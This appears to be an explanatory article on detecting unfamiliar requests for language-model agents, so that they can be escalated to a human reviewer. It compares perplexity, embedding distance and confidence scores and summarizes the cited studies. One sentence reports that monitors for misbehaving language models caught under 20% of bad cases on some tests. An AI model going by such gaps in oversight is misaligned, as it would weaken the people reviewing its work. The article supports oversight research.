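# How well perplexity, embedding distance, semantic entropy and stated confidence detect unfamiliar tasks for language models

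## What makes a request unfamiliar and how a detector is scored

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model reads requests and acts on them, for example by sending messages, editing files or moving money. Anyone who runs one needs a rule for when to escalate, which means passing a request or a half-finished task to a person or a stronger model. An obvious rule is to escalate whatever is unfamiliar. Machine-learning researchers have worked on spotting unfamiliar inputs for about a decade, under the name out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. An input is out-of-distribution if it comes from a different source or kind of data than the training or reference data, and in-distribution if it resembles that data. The four scores usually considered for language models are perplexity, distance between embeddings, semantic entropy, and the confidence a model states when asked.

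Suppose a company lets a purchasing agent read incoming invoices and purchase requests, match them to orders and pay them, with a manager available for the doubtful ones. Showing the manager everything would defeat the purpose and might not make the process much safer. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 33.6% said they had become less careful with them over time. The study also cites a figure that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts. Yet 63.6% of the same respondents said they check a request more carefully when it is unexpected. A filter that passed on only the unexpected requests would direct the manager's attention roughly where people already try to direct their own.

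### Three senses of "unfamiliar"

A request can be unfamiliar because its text is unlike the reference data (the past requests used to fit the detector), because the task is beyond the model's competence, or because nobody has approved anything like it before. These three groups of requests usually overlap considerably, which is probably why people treat them as one.

Suppose every invoice so far has been in English, and the regular paper supplier now sends its monthly bill in Portuguese. The text is very different from anything in the reference data, but a current language model reads Portuguese easily, and the manager has approved the same order at the same price thirty times. Escalating the bill wastes her time. Now suppose a payment request is on the standard template and for an ordinary amount, but the supplier is one nobody at the company has dealt with. The text is entirely typical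 and the agent can carry out the request, but the manager would want to see this one most, since invoice fraud looks like this. The model can also get a request wrong when both the text and the supplier are familiar. For example, a known supplier might send its usual form with a total that depends on a volume rebate, which the model calculates incorrectly.

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how far "unlike the training data" differs from "the model will be wrong" for image classifiers. Using the known labels of 27 test collections, they simulated a perfect detector, which rejected every out-of-distribution (OOD) image and accepted every in-distribution image, and counted how many of the classifiers' errors it stopped. In some collections the OOD images showed classes the classifier had never learned, so any answer on them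 had to be wrong. Even there, the median share of errors caught was below 93%, because the classifier also erred on in-distribution images. With blurred, brightened or maliciously altered images, the share was lower still, and the detector rejected many images that the classifier got right. Brightening the images by a factor of two cut one network's accuracy from 94% to 80%, but the definition of OOD doesn't settle whether such images count.

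So a better OOD detector would not close the gap. For a language model trained on much of the web, needless rejections, like that of the Portuguese invoice, are probably the larger part of the problem.

The closest published match to all three senses comes from aviation. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tests three monitors on a program that finds the runway in images taken during landing. The first checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the approach cone that engineers had designed the system for. The second checked whether simple properties of the image, such as brightness, were extreme compared with the training images. The third compared the model's internal values with those from its correct detections. The program erred on about 20% of 2,212 test images. Each monitor alone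 stopped errors on 4% to 5% of all images, and the three together on 9.7%, so they mostly caught different errors. Together they also rejected another 31% of the images, on which the program would have been right, so about three in four rejections were needless.

The purchasing manager's approvals are a history of one person's decisions, unlike an approach cone, which is a rule written in advance. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried to learn from such histories. They asked 205 people which personal data they would let an imagined assistant share, and trained a system to predict the answers. Its accuracy was 66.9% without any record of the user's earlier decisions. Adding decisions from one to four earlier queries improved accuracy by 10.8%, and the full system reached 85.1%. A user's past decisions evidently contain information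 that the request lacks.

This record is imperfect, though. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) separates what a task requires from what a user wants to be asked about. For example, a user may ask an agent to book an airport ride and still want it to check before booking.

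### What the four scores look at

Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a language model, based on the average log-probability of its tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes). Anyone with access to these probabilities can compute it for the request or the model's answer.

Embedding distance measures how far a request's embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent it internally, is from the embeddings of a set of reference texts. The measure is often Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the reference texts vary in each direction. Embedding distance requires access to the model's internals and the reference texts.

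Semantic entropy measures how widely a system's answers spread over different meanings when it answers the same request several times. Ordinary access is enough to collect the answers, but Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, put the cost of some methods of this type at 2 to 20 times that of a normal run, or more.

Verbalized confidence is the probability of being correct that a model gives in its output, in words or numbers. Obtaining it requires only the ability to prompt the model.

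The practical constraints are tighter for agents. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) points out that most frontier models don't consistently supply token probabilities, and that repeating every step of a long task several times is prohibitively expensive. Stated confidence is cheap and available from every model, but it has no theoretical basis.

None of the four scores uses the approval record. One could fit an embedding distance to approved requests only, but it would measure how far a new request's text is from approved text, and the request naming the unknown supplier differs from that text by one name.

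### Thresholds, recall and AUROC

A detector flags a request when its score is above a threshold or, for stated confidence, below it. Flagged requests go to the manager, and the agent proceeds with the rest. Recall is the share of unfamiliar requests that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of familiar requests that it flags. Moving the threshold to flag more requests raises both. Developers often have to set the threshold using familiar requests alone, for instance at the value that only 1% of past requests exceed, because nobody has a representative sample of unfamiliar ones. This fixes the false positive rate as long as future familiar requests resemble past ones, but recall remains unknown.

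To compare detectors without picking a threshold, researchers plot recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold and measure the area under the curve, the AUROC. *OpenOOD* (2022), a benchmark for OOD detectors, explains that this area is the probability that a random case from one group scores higher than a random case from the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Oh and colleagues, for example, tried to predict from token probabilities and stated confidence whether two agents would succeed or fail at simulated customer-service tasks, and got AUROCs between 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, and 0.69. These AUROCs measure how well the scores separated failed tasks from successful ones, not how well they detected unusual text.

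Another common measure, FPR95, describes one point on the ROC curve, and its meaning depends on which class counts as positive. Many papers, including *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022), treat in-distribution inputs as positive. FPR95 is then the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs. For a manager's review queue, it is more natural to treat unfamiliar requests as positive. FPR95 is then the share of ordinary requests sent to her when the threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. The choice of positive class doesn't affect AUROC, but it generally changes FPR95.

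An AUROC also means little without knowing which inputs the detector had to tell apart. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the reference data, while far-OOD inputs hardly resemble it at all. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes near-OOD inputs as difficult to detect and far-OOD inputs as very easy. If the purchasing agent has only ever handled stationery, a catering invoice is near-OOD and a request for a poem is far-OOD. Which kind a test contains depends largely on how researchers build it. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (Lang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) describes tests that hold out some categories of a dataset and others that borrow texts from another dataset. The borrowed texts will often be easier to detect. The survey also distinguishes semantic shift, where a new category of input appears, from a change of domain or style within a known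 category, such as the change of style in the Portuguese invoice. It concentrates on semantic shift.

Detection methods can fail badly on near-OOD inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether Mahalanobis distance could pick out dogs. It reached an AUROC of only 0.537. Training had not required features that separate dogs from cats, so the network had not learned them. Li and colleagues conclude that no amount of tuning will fix these methods, because they detect unusual internal features or uncertainty between known labels rather than whether an input comes from a different source.

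Their main evidence concerns classifiers with a fixed list of labels. Language models learn from far broader text and may well preserve more of the relevant distinctions. Still, the unknown supplier is somewhat like the dog, because it is one new name in an otherwise typical invoice, and training may not have taught the model to give that name much weight.

### Ranking cases and stating probabilities

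Recall, false positive rate and AUROC all measure discrimination, the ability to rank the cases that need review above those that do not. Calibration, by contrast, measures how closely the probabilities a system gives match how often the predicted events happen. An agent that states 90% confidence on each of a thousand payments and gets 900 of them right is well calibrated on those payments.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the cases into bins of similar confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

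$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b \rvert$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. It doesn't require bins. Lower values are better for both the Brier score and the binned measure.

A detector's calibration can be very different from its discrimination. In a hypothetical example, two agents each handle 1,000 payments and get 700 right. Agent A always states 70% confidence, so its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, which makes its confidence useless as a trigger. Agent B states 99% confidence when it is right and 95% when it is wrong. It is very overconfident, with an ECE of about 0.29, but a threshold at 97% would send the manager all 300 errors and nothing else. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination, and A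 gets the better score (0.21, against 0.27 for B) even though its confidence can't identify errors.

B's fault is also easier to fix. Yang and colleagues list several standard methods for adjusting confidence figures after training, and a correction fitted to past payments could move B's 99% and 95% to nearly 100% and 0%. No such correction could separate A's right answers from its wrong ones, because A reports 70% for all of them. Calibration does matter when the company uses confidence to calculate expected loss. A 2% risk of error on a €10,000 payment is an expected loss of €200, which the company can weigh against ten minutes of the manager's time, but only if about 2% of payments given that risk are actually wrong.

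### How many flags are right

The manager experiences none of these measures directly. What she notices is how many of the flagged requests deserved her attention, and that share, the precision, depends on how common unfamiliar requests are. With recall $r$, false positive rate $f$ and a fraction $\pi$ of unfamiliar requests,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are unfamiliar, and a hypothetical detector has 45% recall and a 1% false positive rate. It flags 45 of the unfamiliar requests and 99 of the 9,900 familiar ones, so 31% of its 144 flags are correct. It misses the other 55 unfamiliar requests. Recall can be lower than this in practice. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested monitors for misbehaving language models, and on some test sets every method caught less than 20% of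 the bad cases.

The same detector gives the manager a very different queue as the share of unfamiliar requests changes:

| Unfamiliar requests in 10,000 | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Total flags | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9 | 11 | 100 | 109 | 8% |
| 100 | 45 | 55 | 99 | 144 | 31% |
| 500 | 225 | 275 | 95 | 320 | 70% |
| 5,000 | 2,250 | 2,750 | 50 | 2,300 | 98% |

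The number of false alarms barely changes across the first three rows. When unfamiliar requests are rare, the manager still has about a hundred needless cases to read, and only one in twelve flags is an unfamiliar request. People stop reading carefully under these conditions. The last row matters because some researchers test with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar examples, as *Out-of-distribution Detection with Boundary Aware Learning* (2021) does. If 98% of a detector's flags are correct in such a test, only 31% would be correct at a company where one request in a hundred is unfamiliar. For rare cases, *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis on models that recognize their own ignorance, suggests the area under the precision-recall curve, which takes the imbalance into account.

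The AUROC does not reflect this problem, because it does not depend on the share of requests that are unfamiliar. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar requests follow bell curves of equal width, the invented detector has an AUROC of about 0.94, which would look excellent in a table of results. Changing the threshold does not solve the problem. To catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar requests, the manager would have to accept flags on about 29% of the familiar ones, or about 2,860 false alarms. If she insists on a false positive rate of 0.1%, she gets about ten false alarms and two out of three flags are right, but the detector catches only 19 of the 100 unfamiliar requests and the agent handles the other 81 on its own.

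## Perplexity against embedding distance in summarization and translation

Perplexity and embedding distance both come from a single run of the model, so an operator could compute them for every request with almost no extra computation. Experiments have given conflicting results about which of them detects unfamiliar text better, largely because teams measured the perplexity of different things and measured embedding distance from different data.

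### Perplexity of a request and of an answer

A language model gives every token a probability that depends on the tokens before it. For a text of $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$,

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the fourth root of 64, about 2.8. The model's average uncertainty is the same as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens at each step. A perplexity of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 1. Many papers report the logarithm of perplexity instead, which is 1.04 in this example and 0 when the perplexity is 1.

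Input perplexity is the perplexity of the request itself. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) uses it as a stand-in for unfamiliarity because outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data. For OLMo, whose training data is available, a statement's perplexity correlated strongly with how often its word sequences occurred in that data.

Output perplexity is the perplexity of the model's own answer, given the request. *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026) converts it into a confidence score for machine-written descriptions of code. A description scores 10 if its perplexity is 1.2 or less, and the score falls linearly to 0 at a perplexity of 8.5. The four tokens above would score 7.8.

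However, low output perplexity is a poor guide to answer quality. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) compares a few generated continuations of a text. One that consisted of repetitions and one in very simple language had the lowest perplexities, while a well-formed short sentence with the word "carrot" in an unusual place had the highest. A model that answers every odd request with the same stock sentence could therefore have very low perplexity.

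### Distance from the reference texts

To measure distance, one first needs a single embedding for the whole text, usually the average of the embeddings of its tokens. With $\mu$ the average of the reference embeddings and $\Sigma$ their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction, the Mahalanobis distance of a new embedding $z$ is

$$\text{MD}(z) = (z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)$$

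Strictly this is the squared distance, but squaring doesn't change the ranking.

Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, which vary independently. The reference texts are centred on (0, 0), with a standard deviation of 4 in the first number and 0.5 in the second. Text A lies at (6, 0) and text B at (0, 2), so A is three times as far from the centre in plain distance. But A is only 1.5 standard deviations out in the first number, while B is 4 standard deviations out in the second. If both numbers follow bell curves, about 13% of the reference texts are at least as far out as A in the first number, and about one in 16,000 is at least as far out as B in the second. The formula gives A a distance of $1.5^2 = 2.25$ and B a distance of $4^2 = 16$.

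Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and many of them don't help tell familiar from unfamiliar inputs. Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, examined an image classifier for which unfamiliar images stood out only along the 120 directions of greatest variation. In the other directions, familiar and unfamiliar images had about the same average distance. Mahalanobis distance adds up every direction, so these obscured the difference, and the AUROC was only 0.75.

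Their remedy is relative Mahalanobis distance. One fits a second mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$ to broad background data and subtracts the distance from that:

$$\text{RMD}(z) = \text{MD}(z;\mu,\Sigma) - \text{MD}(z;\mu_0,\Sigma_0)$$

Where the reference and background data vary equally, the two terms cancel. Suppose that web pages in general are also centred on (0, 0), with standard deviations of 4 and 2. A text at (12, 0) has a Mahalanobis distance of 9 from both the reference texts and the background, so its relative distance is 0. It is as unusual for the web as it is for this collection. B still has a relative distance of $16 - 1 = 15$. The subtraction in effect compares two probabilities, which one can also do with two language models.

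On the image test the AUROC rose to 0.81, and in a simulation with one useful direction among many useless ones it rose from 0.83 to 1.00. Fine-tuning the network on the reference task nearly eliminated the gain on most of the tests. For requests to a digital assistant, the AUROC with the older language model BERT rose from 0.75 to 0.92 without fine-tuning, but with fine-tuning both distances reached 0.98. The team guesses that fine-tuning had already removed most of the useless directions.

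### A news summarizer and a translator

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) made the case against perplexity in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, which compared it with embedding distance. They used two models of an older kind, in which an encoder reads the input, a decoder writes the output, and the whole model does one task. They fine-tuned the summarizer PEGASUS on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with very short summaries, and trained an English-to-French translation model on the WMT15 collection.

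For the summarizer, the reference distribution was fitted to 10,000 examples from XSum and the background distribution to 10,000 from C4, a web crawl. For the translator, the reference distribution used 100,000 sentence pairs from WMT15 and the background distribution used 100,000 from ParaCrawl, also a web crawl. Input and output embeddings were fitted separately. The reference outputs were the summaries and translations in the datasets, while the background outputs were generated by the model. A simple classifier was also trained to separate reference embeddings from background ones.

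A detector succeeded in this test if it scored a text from another dataset above a held-out text from the model's own dataset. The quality of the summary played no part. CNN/Daily Mail and Newsroom, which holds articles from 38 publications, served as near-OOD data. The far-OOD data consisted of Reddit stories, forum discussions and casual chats. These are the AUROCs for the summarizer:

| Score | CNN/Daily Mail | Newsroom | Reddit | Forums | Chats |
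|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output perplexity | 0.424 | 0.665 | 0.909 | 0.800 | 0.851 |
| Input Mahalanobis | 0.651 | 0.799 | 0.974 | 0.977 | 0.995 |
| Input relative Mahalanobis | 0.828 | 0.930 | 0.998 | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Output Mahalanobis | 0.944 | 0.933 | 0.985 | 0.973 | 0.985 |
| Output relative Mahalanobis | 0.958 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 0.993 | 0.998 |
| Output classifier | 0.989 | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

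On CNN/Daily Mail, perplexity did worse than guessing, because the model gave its summaries of these articles higher probabilities than its summaries of BBC articles. One reason may be that the summarizer wrote only "All images are copyrighted" for many CNN articles. A stock sentence like this probably has very low perplexity. Human raters gave the lowest mark to two of these summaries, for stories about a man who fled from the police and a potato crisp shaped like a skull. Ren and colleagues don't report either summary's perplexity. Averaging the perplexity over ten outputs, with random parts of the network switched off each time, raised the AUROC only to 0.497 and took ten times the computation.

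The output distance beat the input distance on CNN/Daily Mail (0.958 against 0.828). Ren and colleagues suggest that bad summaries look very different from the reference summaries. If so, the output distance detects some bad work as well as unfamiliar requests, which is useful for escalation. But the model has to do the work before anyone can compute the score.

For the translator, the AUROC of output perplexity ranged from 0.343 on IT texts to 0.657 on the Koran. The relative distance of the input had AUROCs of 0.957 on the Koran, 0.959 on IT texts and 0.969 on film subtitles. For news texts from other WMT test sets, its AUROCs were between 0.798 and 0.866.

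### Legal text and the meaning of a miss

Every score failed on legal text, with AUROCs from 0.355 to 0.511. Two translation-quality scores included as baselines did no better. Replacing the background data with sentences from C4 lowered the AUROC of the input's relative distance from 0.389 to 0.269.

Ren and colleagues looked for the cause in the vocabulary. The translator's training data contained 48.8% of the distinct words in the legal test set, the highest share for any test set. The share for held-out text from WMT15 itself was 45.4%. The legal text therefore resembled the training data on the surface, even though it came from another source.

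The model also translated the legal text best. Legal translations averaged 0.781 on BLEURT, an automatic quality measure from 0 to 1, against 0.674 for the held-out WMT15 text. No detector flagged the legal translations, which is the right result for a company that wants to escalate bad ones. The benchmark counts them as misses only because it defines unfamiliarity by source. By the same reasoning, some of the successes were needless flags. Relative distance detected the news collection newstest2014 with an AUROC of 0.798, but its translations averaged 0.731, which is also better than the held-out text.

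### Judging the quality of an answer

Ren and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment on what they call selective generation, in which the model keeps the answers that a score predicts to be good and withholds the rest. Three paid raters marked each of 400 summaries, 100 from each of four sources, on a scale of 1 to 5. The team measured agreement between a score and the ratings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of summaries that the score and the ratings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Some versions also adjust for ties. A tau of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

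| Score | BBC | CNN/Daily Mail | Reddit | Chats | All four together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Output relative Mahalanobis | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Both, summed as percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.350 | 0.168 | 0.237 | 0.415 |

With only 100 summaries per source, values below about 0.1 are hard to tell from zero, but the pattern is still fairly clear. On BBC articles, perplexity gave some idea of which summaries were good and distance gave almost none. On chats, the reverse was true. Ren and colleagues explain this with a common distinction between ambiguity in what to write next, which perplexity reflects, and a lack of training data, which distance reflects. A model needs enough training data before its probabilities are very informative.

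In translation, perplexity was the better single predictor of quality, even though it had failed to detect unfamiliar sources. Across all the translated sentences, its tau was 0.286, against 0.195 for relative distance of the input. Distance separated the sources well. Legal text had the lowest AUROC and the best translations, while the Koran, subtitles, IT texts and Reddit comments had the four highest AUROCs and the four lowest quality scores. Within the Koran or the IT texts, though, the tau for distance was slightly negative. An operator could therefore use distance to identify the kinds of document likely to be translated badly, but not the individual sentences.

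The two scores worked best in combination. Withholding answers in order of their summed ranks removed the Reddit and chat summaries first and kept nearly all the BBC and CNN/Daily Mail summaries until about 30% of the output was withheld. For translation, perplexity alone beat distance alone whenever less than 65% of the output was withheld. Most companies would be in that range, since having a manager review two thirds of an agent's work defeats much of the purpose of delegating it.

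### More tasks, and French copied with confidence

Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models*, repeated the comparison with other encoder-decoder models and added question answering. One of their scores is based on the average probability per token of the best output, so it ranks cases exactly as output perplexity does. As in Ren and colleagues' first experiment, the task was to detect texts that came from another source, were in another language or had their words shuffled.

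An English-to-German translation model that was given French often copied the French into its output and assigned the copy high probability. Output probability detected the French inputs with an AUROC of 0.33, compared with 0.92 for the Mahalanobis distance of the input. When a summarizer of film reviews was given BBC news, the AUROC was 0.23 for output probability and 1.00 for Mahalanobis distance. When a question-answering model was given Russian, it was 0.54 for output probability and 1.00 for Mahalanobis distance.

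With the English-to-Russian translator, however, output probability did better than distance at detecting French (0.88 against 0.74) and transcripts of read-aloud speech (0.98 against 0.86). The two translators started from the same pretrained model and received the same French texts. Evidently, the type of unfamiliar text isn't enough to predict which score will work better.

### A test that perplexity wins

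In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) tested the scores on Pythia-160M, a small decoder-only model. Current chat models are also decoder-only, meaning that a single network reads the request and continues it. The reference data was the Pile, the large and varied text collection Pythia was trained on, and the unfamiliar texts came from five other sources. The model generated nothing, so the perplexity was that of the input. A detector again succeeded when it ranked text from another source above reference text.

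| Unfamiliar text | Input perplexity | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4chan posts | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| Company annual reports | 48.3 | 54.7 |
| Articles on long COVID | 89.5 | 75.5 |
| Clinical records | 85.9 | 75.7 |
| Tweets | 99.2 | 97.9 |
| Average AUROC, in percent | 77.6 | 67.8 |

Perplexity detected unfamiliar text better than embedding distance on four of the five sources. Neither score would make a good trigger by itself, because at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar text, perplexity flagged on average 41% of the unfamiliar text and distance flagged 24%.

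The most obvious difference from the older experiments is the kind of perplexity used. Input perplexity measures how improbable the request is under a model of the training data, which is nearly the definition of out-of-distribution. Output perplexity measures how improbable the answer is, so it can be very low when the model gives a stock answer to an unfamiliar request.

The reference data probably matters as much. BBC news is narrow, so a single bell curve can describe it fairly well. The Pile mixes many kinds of text, so a single bell curve fitted to it must be very wide, and plenty of unfamiliar text will fall inside it. The team also used plain Mahalanobis distance on Pythia. Relative distance might have done better, but it needs background data broader than the reference data, and little is broader than the Pile.

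Averaging token embeddings can also hide differences between texts. Hofmann and colleagues illustrate this with texts of two tokens. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and unfamiliar texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Both kinds average to roughly (0, 0), so no distance between averages can separate them. Their proposed method, AP-OOD, learns which tokens to weight instead of averaging them all equally. With the same Pythia model it reached an average of 86.7%, above perplexity, so the embeddings held the necessary information and the usual way of computing the distance lost it.

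Averaging doesn't explain why 4chan posts came out at 35%, well below guessing, but a mechanism described in Saghir (2026), *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, might. The average squared distance of a group of texts from the reference centre is the sum of how far the group's own centre has moved and how widely its members scatter around that centre. If the unfamiliar texts are much alike, their small scatter can outweigh the shift, and most of them end up closer to the reference centre than ordinary texts do. Saghir found this with hate speech. A classifier trained on labelled examples separated it from other tweets with an AUROC of 0.644, while a distance computed from the same features got 0.444. Those features describe how embeddings change from layer to layer, so the parallel with Pythia is only suggestive.

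Saghir also found that text length can inflate results. One distance-based score detected spam messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but only 0.530 after Saghir matched the spam and ordinary messages for length. Short texts tend to have high perplexity because the model has little context to predict from, so some of the 99% on tweets may come from length. Length may also have inflated the older results on chats, which are probably much shorter than BBC articles. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) traces another weakness, in image models, to differences in the overall size of the embeddings.

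Hofmann and colleagues also reran the older experiments, and their results make the advantage of distance look less certain. In summarization, perplexity did worse again, averaging 64% against 88% for Mahalanobis distance of the input. In translation, it did slightly better, with 72% against 71%. Their explanation is that a source sentence leaves little freedom in how to translate it, so uncertainty over the wording is a sign of trouble, whereas an article has many good summaries, so uncertainty between them means little.

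This explanation is incomplete, because Ren and colleagues found that perplexity did worse in translation than in summarization. Across the eight translation datasets the two teams shared, the average for plain input distance barely changed (0.69 in 2022 and 0.71 in 2026). The average for output perplexity rose from 0.46 to 0.72, and its score on film subtitles rose from 0.36 to 0.91. Both teams trained their translator on WMT15, but Ren and colleagues trained for 2 million steps and Hofmann and colleagues for 100,000. Longer training may lead a translator to give high probability to whatever it writes, though neither paper tests this. Either way, operators shouldn't assume that a perplexity threshold will keep working after the model is trained further.

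The Pythia test also favors perplexity more than the purchasing company's real use would, because the reference data in the test was the model's own training data, while the company's reference data is its past invoices. A request for a poem is nothing like an invoice, but it may still have low perplexity under a general language model, which was trained on many poems. The company can choose the reference data for embedding distance, but can do so for perplexity only by training a model on its own requests.

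### Wrong answers at near-zero log-perplexity

Even where perplexity works on average, it can miss individual errors completely. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* for a simple task in which a model has to copy a string of zeros and ones.

The proof assumes a decoder-only model that uses a common positional encoding and always outputs its most probable token. Suppose such a model correctly copies some string, however far the string is extended, and gives each correct bit a probability of at least $1-\gamma$. Then for every sufficiently large length there is another string that the model copies wrongly, although the log-perplexity of the correct answer is barely above $-\log(1-\gamma)$. If the model gives each correct bit of the original string a probability of 1, so that $\gamma = 0$, this log-perplexity approaches zero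 as the strings get longer.

The argument starts from an earlier theorem that, in these models, two inputs of equal length that end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of their positions produce almost the same output probabilities. Flipping one bit in a very long string changes only a tiny fraction of it, so the model's probabilities hardly move, and it writes out the original string with the flipped bit wrong. That error adds one large term to the log-perplexity, but the formula divides it by the length. For example, if the string has 1,000 bits and the model gives the flipped bit a probability of 0.001 and every other bit 0.9999, the correct copy has a log-perplexity of about 0.007 and a perplexity of about 1.007, even though the copy the model writes is wrong.

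Veličković and colleagues tested the effect on Gemma 3 4B, a small general-purpose model from Google, using a string of zeros and the same string ending in a one. As the strings grew longer, the probability of a correct copy fell sharply for the string ending in a one, while the two strings' log-perplexities converged. The results were noisy, partly because the model sometimes tried to end its answer early.

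The theorem guarantees that such errors exist for long enough inputs, but not that they are common. It also concerns the perplexity of the correct answer, which a deployed agent doesn't have. The agent could compute only the perplexity of its own answer, which in this setting can't be higher than the correct answer's, because the model writes its most probable token at each step. So these errors are somewhat harder for an operator to detect from perplexity than the theorem alone suggests.

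A second experiment in the paper tested whether perplexity can help choose between models. The team trained a model to tell whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones, and saved a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of familiar length, copies with lower perplexity were nearly always more accurate (the correlation between perplexity and accuracy was −0.94). On strings of 128 bits, the correlation was positive, and the most accurate copy had one of the worst perplexities. A developer who picked the copy with the lowest perplexity on these unfamiliar inputs would probably have picked an inaccurate one.

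The division by length also affects the request from the unknown supplier. Suppose a 400-token invoice has a log-perplexity of 1.0, and replacing a familiar supplier's name with a new one lowers the log-probability of each of the name's four tokens by 5.5, making each about 245 times less likely. The invoice's log-perplexity rises by only 0.055, and its perplexity rises from 2.72 to 2.87. Ordinary invoices surely differ from one another by more than that.

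## Telling known from unknown topics in text classification

A bank's chatbot sorts each customer message into one of a fixed list of intents, such as making a transfer or checking a balance, and acts on the result. If a message has some other intent, none of the labels fits, so the chatbot will handle it wrongly however confident it is. Researchers reproduce this situation by removing some topics or intents from a labelled dataset and fitting a system to the rest. A score succeeds if it ranks texts on the removed topics as less familiar than texts on the known ones.

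A classifier with fixed labels is certain to mislabel any text on an unknown topic, so for such a classifier this test is close to what escalation requires. A language-model agent is more flexible, and the purchasing agent may cancel an order correctly even if it has never done so before. But a first request to change a supplier's bank details is also new, and the manager would certainly want to see it.

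### Background shift and semantic shift

Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, divided unfamiliar texts into two kinds. They assumed that a text $x$ has semantic features $\phi_s$, which depend on its label $y$, and background features $\phi_b$, which don't. In a review, "best" is semantic because it indicates a positive opinion, while "movie" or "book" is background. In a background shift, the style or subject matter changes but the labels still apply, as with the Portuguese bill. In a semantic shift, the meaning changes, usually because a new class appears, as with the request to change bank details.

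A classifier estimates the probability of each label given the text. Background features are equally probable under every label, so they cancel:

$$p(y\mid x)\;\propto\; p(\phi_s\mid y)\,p(y)$$

A language model estimates the probability of the whole text, which includes both parts:

$$p(x)=p(\phi_s)\,p(\phi_b)$$

A classifier's confidence should respond only to semantic shift. Perplexity should respond to changes in both meaning and style, but ordinary variation in style can mask a small change in meaning.

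The team tested this on 14 pairs of datasets. For confidence, they fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa as a classifier and took the highest probability it gave to any label, which is a computed number and not a confidence stated in words. For perplexity, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on the familiar texts. These are the AUROCs for six of the pairs:

| Familiar texts | Unfamiliar texts | Perplexity | Confidence | Change in classifier accuracy |
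|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Business reviews | 0.987 | 0.575 | +0.6 points |
| Business reviews | Short film reviews | 0.989 | 0.859 | −9.3 points |
| SNLI (inference) | RTE (inference) | 0.946 | 0.787 | −22.6 points |
| RTE (inference) | SNLI (inference) | 0.812 | 0.451 | +6.9 points |
| 5 news topics | 36 other news topics | 0.602 | 0.789 | no correct label |
| 4 Wikipedia categories | 10 other categories | 0.754 | 0.888 | no correct label |

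Perplexity performed best on 11 of the 12 background shifts, and confidence did best on both semantic shifts. Two pairs are weak evidence for confidence's advantage on semantic shifts, though later work supports it.

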